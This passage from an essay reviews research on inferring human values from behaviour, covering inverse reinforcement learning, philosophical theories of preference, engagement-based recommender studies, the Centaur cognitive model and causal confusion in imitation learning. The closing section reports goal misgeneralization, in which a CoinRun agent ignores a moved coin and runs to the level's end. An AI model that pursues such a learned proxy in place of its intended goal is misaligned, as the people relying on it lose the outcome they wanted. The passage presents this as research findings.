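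Benac and colleagues assume that the experts chose almost perfectly and ask how much hidden information would be needed to explain their actions on that assumption. Their method first runs ordinary IRL on the recorded data and holds the resulting reward function fixed. It then adds local adjustments to the reward for each patient or journey, using a penalty to keep them few and small. The total size of the adjustments estimates how much decision-relevant information is missing.

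They tested this on simulated travellers who turned left or right at a junction according to a variable hidden from the system. Ordinary IRL matched 67.9% of actions near the junction and nearly all of them elsewhere, while the adjusted version matched 99.6% near the junction. The adjustments averaged 1.2 in size. The average was 1.1 when one hidden variable governed two junctions and 2.7 when two independent variables did, so it tracked the amount of hidden information rather than the number of junctions.

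The method also gave sensible results on real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure:

| What the system could see | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched after adjustment | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and variables that say little about treatment | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

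The third column shows how well the method can explain past decisions, not how well it can predict new ones, because the system fits each patient's adjustments to the same decisions it is explaining. The method also can't recover the missing facts or distinguish them from errors. If a doctor habitually gave some patients the wrong treatment, this would look like missing information too. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that preferring their explanation means trusting the doctors more than the data. That trust may be reasonable in intensive care, but it would be a poor assumption about the smoker.

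### People who are still learning

People also choose badly because they haven't yet found out what they like. Someone new to films may try several genres before settling on thrillers, and a system that assumes they already know what they like will mistake these experiments for preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from two kinds of learner.

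A *no-regret* learner's average loss compared with the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. An observer who always recommends whatever the learner chose last will do almost as well as the learner. But no method can guarantee that the observer finds out how much the learner values the other options. Someone who picks thrillers from the first day may like nothing else or like every genre equally, so if thrillers become unavailable, the observer won't know what to suggest.

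The second kind of learner follows the noisy-choice rule, using reward estimates that become accurate with experience. It continues to choose less attractive options occasionally, and these mistakes are informative, as they were with noisy comparisons. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate the rewards from the choice frequencies in the whole record, with an average error that shrinks as the record grows, because later choices gradually outweigh the early, misguided ones. The proof requires the observer to know β, and it covers only options that the learner has tried. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that similar guarantees hold for two other ways of measuring the observer's error.

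They acknowledge that people don't fit the noisy-choice rule exactly. A more important limit for learning values is that both results concern people whose beliefs eventually become correct. If a smoker never hears that smoking is harmful, the observer never sees an informed choice that could correct what the early ones suggested.

### Learning the biases as well

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that the planner and the reward can't both be learned from behaviour without any assumptions, but learning both may still be possible with a few. In a simple simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. A rational person would finish it on the first day or never, so after six days of waiting, the standard model assigns a very high probability to her not caring about it. When she does the work, the model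 treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it started.

A second model allowed for the possibility that Alice was a *hyperbolic discounter*, someone who gives so much extra weight to the present that starting tomorrow always looks better than starting today. It estimated the strength of this bias together with her reward for finishing, and it never assigned a high probability to the idea that she didn't care about finishing. However, the researchers made this inference much easier by specifying which bias to consider and how unpleasant the work was, and by giving the model observations of one person all the way to the deadline.

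A known bias can make behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person moving near a hole, with rewards in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so the choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist risks falling in and heads for the larger reward, so an observer can tell which reward is larger, but only if they know the person is an optimist.

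*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) explores the more ambitious aim of learning the planner without listing the biases in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt of this kind promising. It starts from a planner that is close to noisily rational and adjusts it to fit someone who errs systematically. This starting point is itself a normative assumption, since it favours explanations in which people are roughly rational.

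Another approach is to learn the planner from behaviour on tasks where the reward is known, then apply it where the reward is unknown. The developers could, for example, pay the parent to play a scheduling game and see how she falls short of the best score. Knowing the reward in some cases would let them separate the planner's effect on her behaviour from the reward's, which more data from her calendar could never do. But this works only if she is playing for the money and her mistakes in the game resemble those in her life. She might plan well in a ten-minute game and still put off a difficult conversation with her manager for two years.

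Steinhardt and Evans mention a proposal to give more weight to choices people make after reflection, for instance after consulting experts or trying the options. *Using lying to detect human values* suggests training a system to recognise when people lie about facts, then applying it to what they say about their values. This method assumes that lying about a value looks like lying about a fact. It would also miss people who sincerely believe they love animals but don't notice how they treat them.

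## Whether there is a value behind the pattern

A learning system can be wrong about what someone values only if there is a fact about what they value. The smoker who didn't know the risks seems to show there is one, since most people would say he cared about his health all along. But economists, philosophers and psychologists disagree about what kind of fact it is, and some doubt that it exists before the person is asked what they value.

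An example from the economist Amartya Sen illustrates the disagreement. A dinner guest takes nothing from a fruit bowl that has one apple left. At another dinner, the bowl has two apples left, and she takes one. She likes apples equally on both evenings, but she thinks it rude to take the last one.

A system that gives an apple the same reward at every dinner can't fit her choices. Suppose it observes ten dinners of each kind, and she behaves as Sen describes at nine of each ten. If taking nothing is worth 0 and β is 1, the best-fitting reward for an apple is −0.35. The system predicts that she takes fruit at 41% of the one-apple dinners and 59% of the two-apple dinners, with the second figure higher only because there are two apples to pick from. The true figures are 10% and 90%. The system would infer that she mildly dislikes apples and that most of her behaviour is noise.

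### Values as patterns of choice

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could study demand without assuming anything about what goes on in a buyer's head. Under his theory of *revealed preference*, someone who picks x when y is available prefers x to y, and the preference is nothing more than the pattern in such choices. The pattern has to be consistent, so a person who once picks x over y should never pick y while x is available. Sen's guest breaks this rule because she takes no apple when the bowl holds only one, but takes an apple when it holds two, although she could still have taken none.

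The usual fix is to treat "the last apple" and "an apple when another remains" as different options. The system then fits her record exactly, with a reward of −2.20 for the last apple and 1.50 for one that leaves another behind. But someone has to decide which differences between bowls count. If every difference counts, every bowl offers new options and no behaviour could be inconsistent. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

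Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must assume something about a person's mind to describe her options, but argues that the preference itself can be a fact about behaviour. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds to the complaint that a pattern of choices can't explain the choices that make it up. She argues that revealed preference theory explains choices by unifying them, without identifying their causes.

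If values are patterns of choice, a learned value is wrong only when it mispredicts what a person would choose, including in situations that haven't come up yet. By this standard, the parent's hours at the office are still a bad proxy for her family's security, because a system that learned the proxy would mispredict her choices after the pay rise. But the standard also implies that Bob, who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, simply values smoking. The pairs of planner and reward that predict the same calendar would also be equally correct, so this standard wouldn't help an assistant choose which reward to maximise.

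### Values as causes of choice

*Private and Public Preferences* argues that "actions reveal preferences" is either a truism or false. A man who joins a riot against the government shows that he would rather riot than not, which is true of anyone who riots. His joining doesn't show whether he wants a new government or only thinks it dangerous to stay on the sidelines, and anyone trying to help him would need to know which.

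Sen and the philosopher Daniel Hausman treat preferences as states of mind that, together with beliefs, cause choices. The guest leaves the last apple because she believes that someone else may want it. She might take it if she knew there was a full crate in the kitchen, and if she thought it was wax, she would leave it for reasons unrelated to manners. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would leave if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option changes what the visitor believes about the host but not how much the visitor likes tea.

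Hausman defines a preference as a comparative evaluation that covers everything that matters to the person. By this definition, the guest prefers to leave the last apple even though she would enjoy it, because her preference results from two of her values, enjoyment and consideration for others. Hausman adds that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter prefers one winner to another but chooses only how to fill in her ballot. Her past ballots help to predict her next one only as far as they show which policies and candidates she likes. He also thinks that Thoma concedes too much. If beliefs help to define the options, someone watching the table cannot tell whether the guest turned down the last apple or what she took to be a wax one.

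If Sen and Hausman are right, a system can predict every choice a person makes and still be wrong about what she values. On their view, there is a real fact about what the parent values, even though her calendar leaves it underdetermined. Her choices are only one kind of evidence about that fact, and what she says about her reasons is another. Sen complained as early as 1973 that economists were neglecting what they could learn by talking to people.

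### Values as the best interpretation

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can work out from scratch what a stranger believes, wants and means, using everything they do and say, only if we assume that they are mostly rational and mostly right about the world. This assumption is called the *principle of charity*. David Lewis proposed similar constraints in 1974, though he also thought of beliefs and desires as inner causes. Daniel Dennett held that if we can reliably predict someone by treating them as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, then they really have those beliefs and desires. On this approach, a person's values are the ones we would attribute to them in the best interpretation of their whole behaviour.

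The guest's behaviour at the two dinners fits "she avoids bowls with an odd number of apples" as well as it fits politeness. Politeness is the better interpretation because it also explains why she holds doors and lets others go first, and because it is hard to see why anyone would care about odd numbers.

This approach changes the status of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. If a person's values are whatever the best interpretation attributes to them, the assumption that people are roughly rational is part of what having values means, rather than a guess about hidden causes that may be false. It follows that the negative of the parent's values was never a serious candidate.

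*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar learner that would assume *resource rationality*, meaning that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning every day. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this assumption may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because it treats people as rational while leaving room for mistakes. It also gives more weight to choices that people make after longer thought. The assumption suits the parent's possible habit better than Bob's addiction, which is harder to describe as a sensible use of time or attention.

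On the interpretive approach, a system makes an error when it attributes a value that a fuller interpretation would overturn. An assistant that has only a person's calendar could easily make this kind of error. But if two interpretations are still equally good after all the evidence is considered, Davidson and Dennett accept that no further fact decides between them, and a system that picks either has made no mistake.

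### Values made in the asking

The guest may have had no attitude to the last apple before the bowl arrived. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct preferences on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of the evidence. People may choose A over B but rate B higher, and they choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than about 10% mortality. Perhaps the guest would take the apple if the host said "do finish these" and leave it if the host asked who hadn't had one yet. If so, she may have had no preference until the host spoke.

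Choices can also change what people want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that people come to value an option more after picking it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. They conclude that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention. An assistant that booked the parent for overtime for two years could therefore help create the ambition it then detected.

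A stronger claim, which has circulated on AI safety forums, is that people have no definite values at all. On this view, values are only descriptions, and several can fit the same behaviour, just as people may count a massif as one mountain or three depending on how closely they look. Values also predict behaviour poorly. In a 1973 experiment by Darley and Batson, 63% of theology students with time to spare helped a man lying in their path, compared with about 10% of those hurrying to give a talk.

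Neither point shows that values don't exist. The hurried students may have cared about both helping and keeping an appointment. The massif's shape stays the same however many mountains people count, and some preferences seem just as stable. Hardly anyone wants to be injured for no reason or to see a loved one die, however the question is worded. The argument is more convincing for unfamiliar choices and choices between closely matched options, which include many of the cases where an assistant would need guidance.

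A system can wrongly assume that an answer to one question on one occasion would hold in other circumstances, even where people construct their values and there was no earlier value to be wrong about. How wrong this assumption is depends on the person. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can use. Someone who has no view and answers only because they were asked provides no information about their values.

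### Reasons instead of rankings

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems, partly because a preference ranks two options without giving the reason. They divide a decision into three steps: evaluate, commensurate (weigh the evaluations against each other) and decide. The guest evaluates taking the apple as both a pleasure and a discourtesy, weighs the two and decides. A system could predict that she would help herself at a full buffet if it had learned both evaluations, but not if it had learned only that she preferred taking nothing to taking an apple.

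This resembles the named values and personal weights in the work of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, except that people can't always weigh the values against each other. Someone who has to choose between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may find that neither option is better and that they aren't equal either, which a single reward number can't represent.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards of its social role, such as being a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. These standards would usefully limit the parent's assistant, for instance by keeping it from encouraging an ambition she didn't have. It would still need to learn what she values, because a good assistant would try to find out why she stays late.

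Some economists would keep preferences as the target but exclude choices that people make under addiction or without full information. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that deciding what to exclude requires a standard that the preferences themselves don't supply. An interviewer who asks people about their values also needs a standard for choosing the questions. To find out whether someone values integrity, the interviewer must already know that a conflict between truth-telling and kindness is a good test. Edelman and colleagues want models that specify what form a value takes without specifying which values people should hold. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical.

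### Asking people what they attend to

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant where they can reconnect with an old friend may check that it is open and intimate enough to talk in, but only the second criterion reflects a value. Klingefjord and colleagues ask people what they pay attention to when they choose, because a word such as "honesty" is too vague. One person who values honesty may attend to the strength of the evidence for a claim, and another to whether their words match their feelings.

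The participants were 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and one about which weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The language model GPT-4 then interviewed them about what a chatbot should consider in its reply. If they answered with a slogan, it could ask about a time they had lived by it, or about someone they admired and what that person would attend to. The interviews produced a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, for 97% of participants, who could edit their cards until they were satisfied.

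Participants then read three stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a character moved from one value to another, and judged whether the character had become wiser. The researchers linked two values when most participants agreed. Participants took a median of 15 minutes to complete the whole process, which produced 85 distinct values with 100 links.

Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. People who started with ideological slogans were as satisfied with their cards as everyone else. When participants chose values that suited their question, they picked cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise, but cards vague enough to suit any situation would give the same result.

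High satisfaction doesn't show that the cards are accurate, and the study didn't compare them with participants' actual choices. Participants said they came out with a better idea of what was important to them. The interview may have uncovered a value they already had or helped to create one. GPT-4 could also have influenced them, since it wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues list this possible influence among their limitations, along with the American sample.

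### When people describe themselves wrongly

LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that systems can't reliably share human values without language. He compares the problem to the one shareholders face when a chief executive acts for them but knows things they don't. Closing a complicated gap in information, he argues, requires communication as rich as language. He may be right, but what people say about themselves may still be inaccurate.

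In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair most often. None of them mentioned its position as a reason. An interviewer who asked what they had focused on would have recorded sincere answers about quality that had little to do with the choice.

Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistencies in people's ratings of chatbot conversations and requests. Such ratings resemble the data developers use to train language models. One person rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request in different words. These are extreme cases. For three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, people's two ratings were within 15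 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. But the errors don't simply average out, because the less consistent raters also gave requests harm scores about 13 points lower.

A long interview may be more reliable than a quick rating, and this can be tested. Ghafouri and colleagues say that genuine preferences tend to stay stable over time, survive changes of wording, fit with related attitudes and predict what people do. The parent's developers could use the last test. If she says that she works late only to pay the mortgage, they can predict that she will go home earlier after the pay rise, then check her calendar. If she keeps staying late, they will have to ask her again, because she may have been wrong about her reasons or may have found a new one.

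## Learning from behaviour recorded at scale

The developers in the parent's case have one calendar and one person to ask about it. Companies that run video sites and social networks have records of millions of people making small choices all day. Even if a single person's record is ambiguous or full of mistakes, a large enough collection might still show what people value.

### What a larger sample corrects

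Suppose a video service wants to know how many of its users want to see clips of street fights. On reflection, 40% would say yes. But the clips are hard to look away from, so 60% of users watch one when it appears, and the service counts watching as wanting:

| Users sampled | Average estimate | Margin of error (95%) | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | ±9.6 points | 40% |
| 10,000 | 60% | ±1.0 points | 40% |
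| 1,000,000 | 60% | ±0.1 points | 40% |

With a hundred times as many users, the margin of error is ten times smaller. The 20-point gap between watching and wanting stays the same, because every sample contains it. Statisticians write the expected squared error of such an estimate as

bias² + variance / n,

where n is the number of independent records and the bias is the part of the error that they share. Only the second term shrinks as n grows, so a million users make the service very confident in the wrong figure.

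More records help when mistakes differ from person to person. If some users click by accident on clips they dislike and others scroll past clips they would enjoy, these errors can cancel out. Large collections may also cover more varied circumstances, for example by including calendars from firms that stopped paying for overtime.

### Two selves and one record of clicks

Recommender systems, which choose what to show each user of a site, are the longest-running attempt to learn what people want from behaviour on this scale. Many of them rank posts or videos by predicted *engagement*, meaning clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, point out that such a system predicts clicks, while its designers hope to identify preferences. Engagement is only a proxy for those preferences, because people can click without thinking.

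*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be fine. The host can't tell the two cases apart by measuring how much the guest ate.

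Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self, who share one record of clicks. The user sees one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, which happens with probability p, the user goes straight on to the next. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. After each item, the considered self is still interested with probability q. While interested, it gets an average value v from each item, but every item also costs it W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. For a user who visits the site, the averages are:

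session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the considered self is interested. The second covers the time after that, when only impulse keeps the user there. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, raising p has this effect:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
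|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the considered self expects a visit to do more harm than good, so the user quits. A platform that measures only session length would see steady improvement until its users suddenly left.

Longer sessions can also be good for users. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions again grow from five items to ten, but the net benefit rises from 5 to 10. The session lengths are the same as in the worst case where users still visit, so the platform can't tell from them which change it has made. Engagement can be a misleading measure even without impulsive clicks, because a long series of instructional videos may keep people watching for longer than one short video that would have answered their question.

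The platform in this model wants to benefit its users and makes no money from their attention, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. Its model of choice is wrong because it treats every click as a considered choice. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying people after their sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed.

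In the model, only the considered self's preferences count as real. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. It is easier to accept when someone regrets three hours of scrolling than when they enjoyed it but feel guilty. The model is also purely theoretical, so it can't show how far engagement and benefit diverge on any real platform.

### What a feed shows and what its users want

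In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter's engagement-based ranking in February 2023. They recruited 806 users and collected two sets of posts for each: the first ten that the ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the posts in random order, answered questions about each one's tone, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it.

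Posts selected by Twitter's ranking expressed more anger than the most recent posts (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Participants wanted to see the selected posts only slightly more than the most recent ones (by 0.06), and for political posts they preferred the most recent ones (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted overall, and for political posts it suggested the opposite of their stated preference.

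Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten posts that each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It contained less anger, more happiness and less hostility between political groups than Twitter's selection. But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and there were fewer posts from political opponents. People's considered answers may express a wish to avoid disagreement as well as to have a better discussion. With only about 20 posts to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, the simulation could not offer many civil posts from opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile posts avoided most of this drawback.

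### Quick choices and considered ones

A platform can use its behavioural data selectively, because people think harder about some actions than about others. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) compared two Facebook algorithms that learn from different kinds of action. The News Feed learns from how people interact with friends' posts, which they do fairly automatically, while "People You May Know" learns from whom they add as friends, which they think about more. They found that the News Feed was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends, but they detected no such bias in the friend suggestions.

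The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that automatic behaviour caused the bias. In 2025, Agan registered online experiments to test the idea directly, and predicted that an algorithm's error grows as the behaviour it learns from becomes more automatic. According to a Becker Friedman Institute research brief, the researchers use "preferences" as shorthand for considered choices and acknowledge that nobody can know for certain what a person truly wants.

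Thinking more doesn't always make people favour their own group less. According to Milli and colleagues, the Facebook research found that ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. On Twitter, however, such ranking seemed to favour people's own political group. Many people may be embarrassed to favour their own race but willing to favour their own party.

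Platforms can also ask people what they would ideally like to choose. In an experiment with 6,488 people, researchers built one recommender around people's actual preferences and another around their ideal ones. The recommender based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but its users were more likely to feel better off and to think their time well spent, and they were willing to pay more for the service. These benefits are self-reported, and a recommender that appeals to someone's ideals may prompt a flattering answer. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) go further and propose algorithms that help people think through what they want before they choose.

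The most direct evidence about values comes from Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label each post with the values it expressed, out of Schwartz's 19. They then calculated how closely these labels correlated with the values that users said they held:

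| What the researchers compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30 across both parties. The algorithm tended to promote the posts among these that matched less well (−0.15 overall). A replication found the same gap between the parties, but its figure for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04).

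Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People often reply to a post because they object to it, and X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the algorithm counts an angry reply as interest, it will show the user more posts that make them angry. The researchers haven't tested this explanation causally, and they have little data on individual engagement (961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people).

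The algorithm also promoted posts about societal security and demoted posts about caring for family and friends. A developer who assumed that the feed promotes what people value would conclude that users care more about societal security than about family and friends. The effects were small, but with enough data they would look very certain. The same users' choices of whom to follow would have been a better measure of their values.

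### Ten million choices in the laboratory

Clicks are recorded on sites that companies designed to attract them. Psychologists record choices under more controlled conditions, though usually from far fewer people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) combined data from 160 experiments into a dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They created a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on text transcripts of the sessions to predict what each participant did next.

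Researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data had been held back from training, measuring the probability it gave to each choice they made. The geometric mean of these probabilities was 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama without the fine-tuning, and 57% for psychologists' models, each built for a particular kind of task. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well in a familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships, and in a gambling task with three options, although the closest training examples had only two.

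A model can predict each next choice well without behaving like a person when it runs on its own. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a task in which one option pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. People notice the swap after a few trials and change their choice. Because they rarely switch, a rule that repeats the previous choice predicts most of their choices. But when the rule is used to play the game, it keeps choosing the first option even after the swap. Centaur predicted choices better than that rule, but when it played on its own it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama adapted more, even though it was worse at predicting.

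The two teams disagree about another task. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur explored unfamiliar options about as much as people do. Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people doing the same task, it did not explore more when it had more choices left to make. An assistant that predicts the parent's evenings may have the same weakness. If it learned the rule "she stays late if she stayed late yesterday", it would be right on most evenings, but it would keep booking overtime after the pay rise.

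Other critics suspected that Centaur's predictions did not depend on the tasks at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four experiments, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat those of the specialised models on all four. When the researchers left only the list of past choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two.

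Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated this kind of test on 27 experiments, using smaller models they had trained on the same data. When they kept the past choices but blanked out what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, predictions fell below chance, so past choices alone are not enough in most tasks. Removing the instructions accounted for only 12.5% of the total loss. Instructions usually include the participant's goal, so these models can predict most choices without a stated goal, although feedback such as points often reveals it.

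Oh and Gobet also tested whether more data would help by training models on a sixteenth of the participants and doubling the number four times. For their largest model, each doubling improved the average score by less than the one before (0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008), so more participants of the same kind would add little. All 14 of their models beat the best model without fine-tuning on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones. They think a wider range of experiments would probably help more than more participants, though they haven't measured this.

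A larger dataset, Psych-201, now covers 208,021 people and 25.9 million responses. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* to compare language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. This training made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison, and the gap was wider in newer models. This may be because people use shortcuts and have biases, while developers train assistants to give correct answers. Some of this loss may be welcome if the aim is for a system to learn values. A perfect predictor of human behaviour would predict that people misjudge risks and put off work they care about, and a system that acted on those predictions would repeat the mistakes.

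Binz and colleagues also gave the models details about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results. The models had learned a good deal about how people in general behave in an experiment, but these details made almost no difference to how well they predicted each participant's responses.

### Choices without reasons

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition. Theories of the mind rule out some behaviour, such as memories becoming easier to recall over time, but Centaur's method rules out almost nothing, because a language model can be fine-tuned on nearly any data with a regular pattern. It could learn equally well from people who pursue their values and from people who systematically fail to, and its predictions would not show which kind of people it had learned from.

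Predictions can still help researchers find the reasons for people's choices. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to study an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts. According to a simple theory, people count the positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this theory got wrong, and in all of them people had sided with the better expert against the majority. The researchers revised the theory so that people weigh both considerations together. The revised theory fitted the choices as well as Centaur did and, unlike Centaur, describes what people were paying attention to.

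It doesn't show why anyone would want the better product. In many of these experiments, the researchers set the goal themselves, for instance by awarding points. The data is therefore a poor source of information about values. But because the reward is known, the data is promising for learning the planner, the process that turns values into actions. The poor results on new experiments suggest that a planner learned from a points game would not yet be reliable for interpreting a parent's working week.

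A value is important to a person across many situations, so a study of values would also need data on the same people in different situations. Oh and Gobet point out that neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 tracks anyone from one experiment to another, and they recommend collecting data from people who complete several different tasks. For the parent, the equivalent would be a record of her weekends, spending and holidays as well as her evenings at the office.

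## Training language models on examples, with and without reasons

Fine-tuning a language model on examples of good conduct trains it to imitate them. Whether it also learns the values behind them depends on what the training process measures.

### Any feature that predicts the example will do

During training, the system sees a situation and gives a probability to each possible action. (For a language model, an action is the next piece of text.) The developers then adjust the system to reduce a score called the *loss*:

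loss = −Σ log P(action in the example | situation).

The loss depends only on the probabilities the system gives to the recorded actions. A system that responds to the value can therefore have the same loss as one that responds to something that always accompanies the value.

Predicting from a proxy can even give a lower loss than predicting from someone's real reasons. Suppose the parent's record also includes her orders from the office canteen, and she orders an evening meal every time she stays late and never otherwise. An assistant that predicts only from the fact that she stays late four evenings out of five has an average loss of 0.50 per evening. One that predicts a late evening exactly when there is a meal order has a loss of 0. One that predicted from her real reasons would probably have a higher loss, because her calendar leaves some of them out. But she orders the meal because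 she is staying late. Once the assistant that relies on meal orders runs her calendar, it has to decide before she has ordered anything, so it sends her home every evening.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the same mistake in a car. A neural network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, and it drives badly. If the designers cover the dashboard, the same network learns to watch for pedestrians and drives well. The general problem, *causal confusion*, is that the system mistakes something that accompanies the expert's actions for their cause.

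As with the tank photographs, held-out examples don't reveal the mistake, because the light comes on in those too. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a realistic driving game that compared two networks of the same design, only one of which was given information about where the car had been. That network predicted held-out demonstrations better, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

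Their remedy is an intervention in which the system learns many policies, each relying on a different set of inputs, and then asks the expert about situations where the policies disagree. If no expert is available, it tests the policies to find which earn the most reward. In the parent's case, the developers could ask whether she would still stay late if the canteen were closed.

Researchers have found no general solution since then. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving systems that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that tie their actions to the camera angle and ignore their instructions. Each problem has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another problem. In one case the paper analyses, copying the input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so more data can't remove the shortcut.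 Asking people to compare options doesn't avoid the problem either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes robot experiments in which systems learned the wrong reward even from large numbers of human comparisons.

### The agent that ran past the coin

A system can also learn a proxy when its designers reward exactly the right thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

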